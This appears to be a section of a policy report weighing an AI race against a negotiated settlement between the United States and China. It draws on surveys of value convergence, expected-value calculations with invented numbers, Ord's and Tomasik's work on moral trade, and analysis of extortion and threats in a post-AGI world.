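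Some evidence suggests that values do converge. Talhelm notes that modernisation has lowered birth rates and raised divorce rates almost everywhere, and that values converged among members of the European Union between 1992 and 2011, though members and non-members diverged. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025), in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 everyday norms. However, a general move towards permissiveness could still widen the differences between societies if some move faster than others.

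Education may be the most promising sign of a common direction. LSE's *Higher education linked to Western cultural values worldwide* (2026) describes a study by Cindel White and Michael Muthukrishna of nearly 270,000 people in 95 countries. In 70% of the countries, highly educated people's values were significantly closer to Americans' than less educated people's were. More education didn't bring people's values closer to those of China, Russia or India, and higher income had no similar association with Western values.

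Muthukrishna argues that school systems everywhere still reflect their Western origins, so students who become more liberal may be absorbing Western values rather than arriving at them independently by thinking more carefully. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know what values people hold after an education that favours no culture, and no such education exists.

These surveys cannot show what values people would hold after long reflection, because few respondents have reflected at length. But they make it less plausible that trade, contact and wealth alone will make the two powers' values converge.

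### Three possibilities, applied to states

Forethought distinguishes three possibilities under good conditions:

- Almost nobody with different starting preferences converges on the same values.
- Humans generally converge with one another, but not with AIs or aliens.
- Convergence is broad, and a fairly high fraction of humans, AIs and aliens end up in the same place.

Many people believe the second possibility, that humans would converge but AIs and aliens would not. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it less plausible than the other two, because what humans have in common seems too vague to lead them all to the same narrow set of values. Something in the world would have to lead them there, such as better arguments for the correct view, or a quality of good experiences that makes whoever has them recognise their value. That would probably lead AIs and aliens to the same values too.

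In narrower versions of the second possibility, only people who share a nationality, religion or moral outlook would converge with each other. The value-based case for dominance needs a version like this, in which Americans, or the citizens of democracies, would converge but their rivals would not.

An earlier example shows how much this matters. Restraint gave the rival a 30% chance of permanent rule and left a 5% chance that nobody controls AI, while racing changed these to 10% and 20%. Count the remaining probability as a victory for one's own side, and give each outcome an invented value:

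| Who converges | Own side wins | Rival wins | Nobody controls AI | Racing | Restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.475 | 0.555 |
| Humans, AIs and aliens | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.575 | 0.580 |
| Own side only | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.421 | 0.393 |

Racing compares worst with restraint if humans' values would converge but an AI's would not, because it puts an AI that would never converge in place of a rival that eventually would. If convergence is broad, racing gains almost nothing. Racing is the better strategy only in the last row of the table.

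Broad convergence is less reassuring about some rivals than the table implies. A regime that locked in its founder's goals would never do the reflection that convergence requires. People could also suffer terribly before a ruler became wise. So a government that expects broad convergence still has good reason to prevent early lock-in, whether by its rival or by itself.

If almost nobody's values converge, a citizen gains little from her country's victory, because her compatriots would also want different futures from hers. If the United States won everything and divided control equally among its roughly 340 million people, each would direct one 340-millionth of the future. For that share to justify even one percentage point of extra risk of death, she would have to value directing the whole future over 3 million times as much as everything she would lose by dying. She may still have strong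 ordinary reasons to want her country to win, such as living under laws she had a say in, but those are reasons to keep her own society free, and a settlement might also do that.

The survey data give little support to the idea that democracies are a natural group. In the latest round, Jackson and Medvedev found that similar levels of political rights were only weakly associated with similar values after accounting for other differences between countries. The standardised coefficient was 0.07, compared with 0.59 for similar incomes and 0.35 for geographic proximity. Disagreement within countries showed no general trend, rising in some and falling in others. *Cultural similarity among coreligionists within and between countries* (White, Muthukrishna and Norenzayan, 2021) found that members of the major world religions share cultural traits with fellow believers abroad. An American Christian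 might therefore converge with Christians in China sooner than with her secular neighbours, though present similarity is weak evidence of future convergence here too.

### The best defence of a democratic victory

Someone can want democracies to win without claiming that their citizens would all come to agree. Free institutions might lead to better decisions even among people who never agree, because they let people argue, experiment and reverse their mistakes. Aschenbrenner's modest reason for preferring democracies is of this kind.

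Some of the support for this comes from the history of moral progress. Forethought points out that people who suffered discrimination often won better treatment by persuading, protesting, striking and building movements, which was easiest where the government allowed it. An autocracy that suppressed such movements would lose one of the few ways of correcting moral mistakes that have worked in the past.

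Distributing power also makes it more likely that someone with the right view has a say. Suppose one person in 1,000 would reach the correct view after reflection and act on it. A ruling committee of seven chosen at random would have a 0.7% chance of including such a person, while an assembly of 5,000 chosen the same way would have a more than 99% chance. A single member could argue and bargain even though she couldn't decide everything, whereas she would have no influence over a government that excluded her.

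This defence is stronger than the claim that democracies converge, but it has gaps. Many of the beings whose interests matter most in future may be unable to campaign. Chickens can't go on strike, and a company could design digital minds that never complained about their servitude, or that even enjoyed it. People may also vote to show loyalty to their group without thinking much about the question. The mechanism also needs time, which a race may not allow.

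Democracies have to survive for their institutions to correct mistakes, but they don't have to rule everyone else, so the value of correcting mistakes doesn't by itself justify dominance. Someone with a linear view of value might answer that a settlement leaves mistakes uncorrected in the rival's share of the future. That is a loss if the rival never opens up politically, but states have to weigh it against the danger that a race would damage the institutions that make a democratic victory worth having.

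### Power-seeking by individuals and by states

If hardly anyone will converge on your values, it can seem that you should gather as much power as you can. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* similarly argues that people who are almost certain that the future won't converge on the correct views should try to make their own views determine the future.

Forethought rejects this for individuals, using a calculation. It assumes that a person has one billionth of all power, and that the future is on track to be worth a hundred-millionth of what it would be worth if that person controlled everything. The second fraction is larger because the person might influence a major decision or trade with others. A very successful career of power-seeking might multiply their power by 100, which would raise the value to one millionth. So if nobody's values converge, the person would gain about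 one millionth of the possible value.

Now suppose that convergence is broad, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and a surviving future would achieve 10% of its potential. Raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000 would also add a millionth of that potential, since 0.00001 × 0.1 = 0.000001. MacAskill thinks that a person who devoted her life to the problem could raise the chance of survival by more than that. She should act mostly as if convergence is broad, because she can achieve more in that case.

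In a footnote to their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill add that this works only for someone who isn't already extremely powerful, as the United States and China are. The essay doesn't extend the calculation to states, so that extension is this report's own, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose a ruler with a linear view of value has sole control of a state with a quarter of the world's power. A race would give him a 50% chance of controlling everything and his rival a 30% chance, with a 20% chance of a catastrophe that leaves nothing. A reliable settlement would let him keep his quarter. If nobody's values converge, the race is worth 0.5 to him and the settlement 0.25, so he gains 0.25 by racing, which is 250,000 times what the individual gained by seeking power.

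Suppose that, if convergence is broad, any future without a catastrophe is worth 0.6. Racing is then worth 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so he loses 0.12 by doing it. He should race if he thinks the chance that nobody converges is more than about one in three. Forethought's argument against seeking power fails for him, because he doesn't need to multiply his power a hundredfold to make an enormous difference.

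If nobody converges, a citizen of a democracy with the same quarter of the world's power would gain only one 340-millionth as much from her country's victory as the ruler would from his. She would have to be more than 99.999999% sure that nobody converges before these considerations favoured a race. The argument against power-seeking therefore applies to her country too if its government acts for citizens like her. It no longer applies if her compatriots would all converge with her, or if a few leaders can direct the state according to their own values. The people who decide whether to race may have far more to gain from a race than the people they represent.

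Even the ruler has reasons to hesitate. Long reflection might change his values too, so a victory today could fix preferences that he would later reject. MacAskill expects that if it turned out that nobody converges, he would care less about what happens on a cosmic scale and more about common-sense goods, and the ruler might feel the same way. If the ruler therefore gave the possibility that nobody converges half as much weight, he would race only if he thought it at least about 50% likely. And if the settlement offered him half of everything instead of a quarter, he would gain nothing by racing even if he were certain that nobody converges.

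## What moral trade could add to a settlement, and what threats could take away

Two governments whose values never converge can still make deals that both think improve the world. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) gives the example of two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian because she cares about animals. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty and doesn't think animals matter morally. They agree that he will stop eating meat and she will give 1% of her income to the poor. Each makes a small sacrifice for something the other considers very important, so both think the deal is good for the world.

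Ord defines moral trade as any trade that differences in moral views make possible, so only one party needs a moral aim. Victoria could also pay a stranger who only wanted the money. Similarly, a government that cares only about wealth and security could sell a moral concession to one that also has moral aims.

*Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik 2013) applies the idea to a race for AGI between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, including the suffering in them, and animal welfarists, who want to end that suffering even if most wild habitats disappear. Each side has a 50% chance of winning, and values winning at 100 and losing at 0, so the race is worth 50 to each. But the ecologists care more about large animals and the diversity of species than about the number of insects. The welfarists could therefore remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those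 the ecologists would miss least, and keep some of every species. Each side might value this compromise at 60.

This race has no risk of catastrophe, so the gain comes entirely from each side giving up what it values least. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Lower Bound on the Importance of Promoting Cooperation* argues more generally that compromise can give each side a larger share of what it wants than its share of power.

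### What a moral trade needs

Both parties have to prefer the deal to what would happen without it, so they need a reasonable idea of what would happen otherwise. Ord imagines two colleagues who plan to give $1,000 each to opposite sides of a gun control campaign. Their donations would roughly cancel out, so both would do better to give the money to Oxfam, which they both support.

The trade can still work when both sides are somewhat overconfident. If each side thinks its own campaigners are twice as effective as the other's, both should still agree as long as they think a dollar for Oxfam does more than 25% as much good as a dollar for their own campaign. If each thinks its own are ten times as effective, that threshold rises to 45%. Overconfidence will also make governments miss good trades if they are too sure of winning a race.

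Each party also needs to know whether the other is keeping the deal. Ord suggests regular checks, or money in escrow that a party would lose if it cheated. No court can hold a superpower's money, but Plan A might have each superpower build data centres near the other's border, which would serve a similar purpose.

It is harder to know whether the other party would have done the same anyway. Paul might have been about to give up meat, and even he may not be sure whether he was. A government that pays a rival to end a cruel practice could be paying for a reform the rival had already planned. The offer might even encourage the practice, just as Ord worries that people could start eating meat in the hope of being paid to stop.

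### How a settlement can be worth more than its shares

Forethought gives an example in which most people want a happy, fairly ordinary society, while a minority want as much happiness as possible anywhere. The majority could take the Milky Way, and the minority could take the other 20 billion or so galaxies within reach. Each group would get nearly everything it could have got by winning control of them all, because the minority would give up only one galaxy and the majority would care little about the others.

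This works only if the majority would be satisfied with one galaxy and safe beside a neighbour with 20 billion times its resources. The majority would also find it hard to attach conditions to the deal. Tomasik points out that representatives from the edge of our supercluster of galaxies would take 55 million years to reach a meeting at its centre, and the decisions would take just as long to get back. He suggests that the parties agree on terms before the first probes leave. They could also put people from both sides in each galaxy, so that each could watch the other.

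Sometimes the parties can share resources instead of dividing them. A "hybrid good" satisfies two moral views at once, and Forethought calls views "resource-compatible" if the same resources can almost fully satisfy both. If one group values only bliss and another mainly values wisdom, they could create a society whose members are both blissful and wise. Suppose each group controls half of all resources and sees no value in what the other would do alone. Separately, each gets 50% of the value it could get from all the resources. A shared society that achieves 80% of that value for each group is better for both, while one that achieves only 40% is worse than staying separate.

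A deal can also end a practice that one side abhors and the other hardly needs. Tomasik imagines a company that trains robots with a method that is effective but makes them suffer. Suppose a government's rival would spend 2% of its resources on digital workers trained this way. The government thinks each unit of resources spent on these workers does 60 times as much harm as a unit of its own resources does good. It values the rest of the rival's resources at 0.2 of its own. If the government's own victory is worth 1, the rival's is worth 0.98 × 0.2 − 0.02 × 60, or about −1, even though the rival would use nearly all its resources harmlessly.

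Keep the earlier odds for a race: 50% for the government, 30% for the rival and 20% for catastrophe. The rival values the government's resources at 0.2 of its own, and switching to a painless method would cost it 5% of the value of its own share. The government offers it 55% of everything in return for a ban on the painful method. With these invented numbers and a linear view of value, the outcomes are:

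| | Worth to the government | Worth to the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Equal split without a ban | 0 | 0.60 |
| 45–55 split with a ban | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Giving up five percentage points in exchange for the ban is far better for the government than keeping its half. The rival's share then does some good instead of serious harm, even though the government thinks no better of the rival's other aims.

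The government could accept an imperfect ban. If the rival secretly kept a tenth of the painful work going, the deal would still be worth 0.49 to the government. The government should still sign if the chance that the deal fails completely and the rival wins everything is below about 23%. Someone who counts good and bad separately, and caps the good at a low level, would need much stricter enforcement.

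### Where the gains are small

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) notes that even if a hybrid good gives two parties with linear views 99.999% of the value each could get from all the resources, each has only doubled what it would get from its half. A hundredfold gain would require a single good that was nearly ideal for a hundred different views. Even doubling is usually unlikely. If one party wants the most efficient possible bliss and the other wants the most efficient possible wisdom, a society that provides both will probably be much less efficient at each.

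Similar views can be the hardest to reconcile. In one of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob both care most about worship but worship different gods, while Claudia cares about the environment. Annie and Bob can't combine their worship, but either might easily make a deal with Claudia. Two governments that each want to lead the world have the same difficulty as Annie and Bob.

Rivalry can also reduce the number of issues on which two sides could trade. Pelc (2025) argues in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, an early draft of a study of American attitudes, that polarisation does this within countries. A vegetarian can trade with an advocate of open-source software because neither cares much about the other's cause. If both causes become part of the same political divide, neither person can help the other without giving up something they care about. The same could happen between the United States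 and China if each came to oppose whatever the other wanted.

Concentrated power also limits trade, because a small group of rulers is unlikely to include anyone with the correct moral view, and people without power have nothing to trade with. Even a broad democracy could shut out a minority if the majority banned something that mattered little to it but intensely to the minority.

That exclusion would matter most if the correct view were linear, because people who held it would gain little from trade and would depend on the resources they started with. Forethought roughly guesses that if one person in 1,000 is altruistic, about one in 100 people with linear preferences might be. Those altruists would still have to agree on the correct view.

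### Goods that many people value a little

People who mostly want different things may still share a weaker wish for a "moral public good", which is something many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty in distant countries. Nobody cares enough to pay for it alone, but everyone might prefer that they all paid.

Forethought imagines a million people who each own a galaxy. They all value flourishing civilisations, but each values copies of themselves 1,000 times as much and doesn't care about copies of anyone else. Without an agreement, each would fill their galaxy with copies of themselves. If they all agreed to create civilisations instead, each would get a million galaxies' worth of something they valued a thousandth as much, and would be 1,000 times better off by their own standards. Two rulers with the same preferences would gain nothing from such an agreement,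 because each would value two galaxies of civilisations far less than one galaxy of their own copies.

In a more detailed example, Forethought divides $100 trillion among basic needs, personal projects and a shared good. Spending on basic needs has diminishing returns, while the value of the other two rises linearly with spending. Everyone values their own projects 5 billion times as much as the shared good.

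| Who decides | Basic needs | Personal projects | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people, separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people, together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Forethought therefore favours spreading power widely, as long as people can act together. Voluntary agreements may not be enough, because everyone would prefer to let others pay for shared goods. One refusal ruins a contract that everyone must sign, but if only 90% must sign, each person is tempted to leave it to the rest. People might even change their own values to stop wanting a shared good, so that nobody could expect them to contribute. Forethought prefers a government, or a small number of governments, that can tax people and spend the money on what they vote for.

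A settlement between two democracies could fit this description fairly well, since each would tax its own citizens and have only one partner to watch. But citizens may prefer to fund projects for their own country. If a nationalist values those projects 100 times as much as a good that the whole world shares, she would do better to pool resources with a billion compatriots than with 10 billion people worldwide. The two countries might then fund almost nothing together, even if each coordinates very well at home.

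Spreading power doesn't always help. If people's personal wants are limited, a single ruler can satisfy his own and spend the rest on the shared good, whereas billions of people might each want to satisfy theirs first. Some people give a fixed fraction of their income to good causes however much those causes achieve, so coordination won't make them give more. The shared aim could also be a bad one, such as punishing wrongdoers excessively.

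Forethought also describes how a single ruler might come to fund shared goods. If he believes many similar decision-makers exist elsewhere in the universe, he may treat his generosity as evidence that they will be generous too. But few rulers are likely to accept this reasoning, so this possibility is a weak reason to worry less about concentrated power.

### Extortion

Trade works because people care about different things, which also makes them vulnerable to threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat many of them unless he gives her resources. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that the payoffs resemble those of ordinary bargaining, since both would rather Bob give in than have Alice carry out her threat. But Bob would have been better off never meeting Alice, whether or not he gives in. Each must also consider what their choice signals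 to others who may make or receive threats later.

The government in the example of the digital workers is especially vulnerable. If it could get a reliable ban, it would prefer any share of the future to the race, so a rival that knew this could demand nearly everything. The rival could also create more suffering workers than it needed, to win larger concessions for stopping. The government might try to prevent this by offering concessions only for ending practices that existed before negotiations began, but a rival that expected such an offer could start early.

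Threats can do great damage even if people rarely carry them out. Suppose 1% of all resources go towards carrying out threats, and each unit spent this way does 50 times as much harm as a well-used unit does good. The future would then lose about half its value even if everything else went perfectly. If each unit did 100 times as much harm, the future would be slightly worse than nothing. Threats that nobody carries out can also do damage, because people with better values may be less willing to make threats and so may lose most of their resources to those who do.

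Forethought asks how likely trade is to produce a future that achieves most of its potential value, depending on which moral view is correct. Its conclusions are roughly these:

| The correct moral view | Some people carry out threats | Nobody carries out threats |
|---|---|---|
| Value has a ceiling; good and bad are combined; bad doesn't weigh much more than good | Likely | Likely |
| Value has a ceiling; good and bad are combined; bad weighs much more | Unlikely | Likely |
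| Value has a ceiling; good and bad count separately | Unlikely, and the future may be worth nothing or less | Likely |
| Value has no ceiling; bad doesn't weigh much more | Unlikely, unless other views are compatible with it | Unlikely, unless other views are compatible with it |
| Value has no ceiling; bad weighs much more | Unlikely | Unlikely |

In the table, two of the three views that put a ceiling on value go from likely success to likely failure once people start carrying out threats. A government that expects a treaty to succeed because value has a ceiling should therefore worry a great deal about extortion. A government with a linear view has less to hope for from trade, with or without such threats. Forethought concludes that preventing them is worth a lot of effort, and that giving a small share of resources to people whose views are easy to satisfy could mean giving up very little.

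These conclusions are tentative. Forethought admits that it hasn't studied threats closely. Little public research exists, partly because people fear that writing about threats will encourage them.

*Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2018) proposes giving an AI system an extra goal that is meaningless in itself. The AI would respond to threats against that goal as it would to threats against what it really cared about, but nothing important would be lost if someone carried them out. The paper acknowledges that the AI might still hand over resources to prevent this. People also can't easily change their own goals in this way. A government could use the method only if it let AI handle the threats and could convince its rival that the AI really had the new goal.

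### Whether one dominant power would prevent extortion

Dominance has the advantage that no foreign power could extort a state that controlled everything. In the example of the digital workers, the settlement is worth 0.36 more to the government than the race. That difference would disappear if people used 0.6% of all resources to carry out threats, and each unit of those resources did 60 times as much harm as a unit of the government's own resources does good.

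But the government has only a 50% chance of becoming the dominant power. The rival has a 30% chance, and if it became dominant, it would use the painful training method everywhere and nobody would be able to pay it to stop. The race also gives both sides reasons to make threats. Even a state that won could face extortion from its own generals or AI companies, or from a faction that gained control of enough computing power.

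Dominance also removes most of the reason to trade. A ruler who controls everything doesn't need anyone's agreement, so people with other moral views would depend on his generosity. If he wanted something terrible, they would have nothing to offer him. So dominance reduces the danger of extortion by making everything depend on the winner's values.

In a reply to *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (Forethought and finm, 2026), the commenter OscarD worries that if the United States and China both expanded into space, they might fight, threaten each other or waste resources by competing. He would prefer a joint "consensus" superintelligence that gave each country some influence over its decisions, which could preserve more than one set of values without rival powers. He thinks moral trades would be easier within a single system than between two.

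That could solve much of the problem of extortion, but neither government would have enough independent power to correct the system. Another commenter proposes that the two governments first agree not to build superintelligence until people know how to do it safely. The difficulties of joint projects also point toward such an agreement.

### What governments would put on the table

States sometimes pay for moral ends. In 1987 Conservation International, a charity, bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount, and in return Bolivia agreed to protect areas of the Amazon. Pelc counts more than 140 similar swaps since then. Norway pays through the Amazon Fund to reduce deforestation in Brazil. Rich countries offer access to their markets in return for better labour and human rights standards. Critics see these conditions as a way to protect domestic industries, but Pelc thinks at least some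 of them reflect real moral concern.

These precedents are encouraging but limited. They mostly involve a rich buyer and a poorer seller, and neither side risks its security. The 2026 agreements between the United States and China dealt with trade, investment, AI incidents and military decisions. Neither government has offered to change how it treats people at home, let alone digital minds, in exchange for something the other values.

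The public might be more open to such trades than expected. Before the 2024 election, Pelc surveyed about 4,300 Americans on deals in which people who disagreed about party politics or abortion would redirect their donations to a cause they both supported. Large majorities were open to the idea, though people with stronger views were less so. Respondents' main practical worry was whether the other side would be honest, followed by discomfort at treating beliefs as something to trade.

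However, people became less willing to make a moral trade themselves after reading about American legislators trading votes. Pelc suggests they may disapprove of politicians who make such deals. If so, a president who traded away a moral commitment could lose support even among voters who would make a similar trade privately.

Tomasik notes that people often become less willing to compromise on a sacred value when offered money, but more willing when the other side also gives up a sacred value. A government that wanted a rival to end a cruel practice might therefore do better to end a practice of its own that the rival abhors than to offer chips or money.

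Räikkä quotes several philosophers who doubt that compromise can settle conflicts of principle the way it can settle conflicts of interest. That is a serious problem if each government insists that the other admit it was wrong. Moral trade requires less, since Paul can stop eating meat without changing his mind about animals. But it won't work if someone's principles forbid the exchange itself. A government that believes any deal with its rival would legitimise tyranny may refuse one that would prevent great suffering.

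A government with no moral aims abroad might be easier to deal with, because it could give up the painful training of digital workers in return for more computing power or a security guarantee, as the rival does in the example. But its indifference would also make it a dangerous extortionist, because it would not mind carrying out its threats. The other government would therefore want the treaty to forbid both sides from creating victims for leverage. The indifferent government would have less to fear from such threats, so it would probably want something in return for signing.
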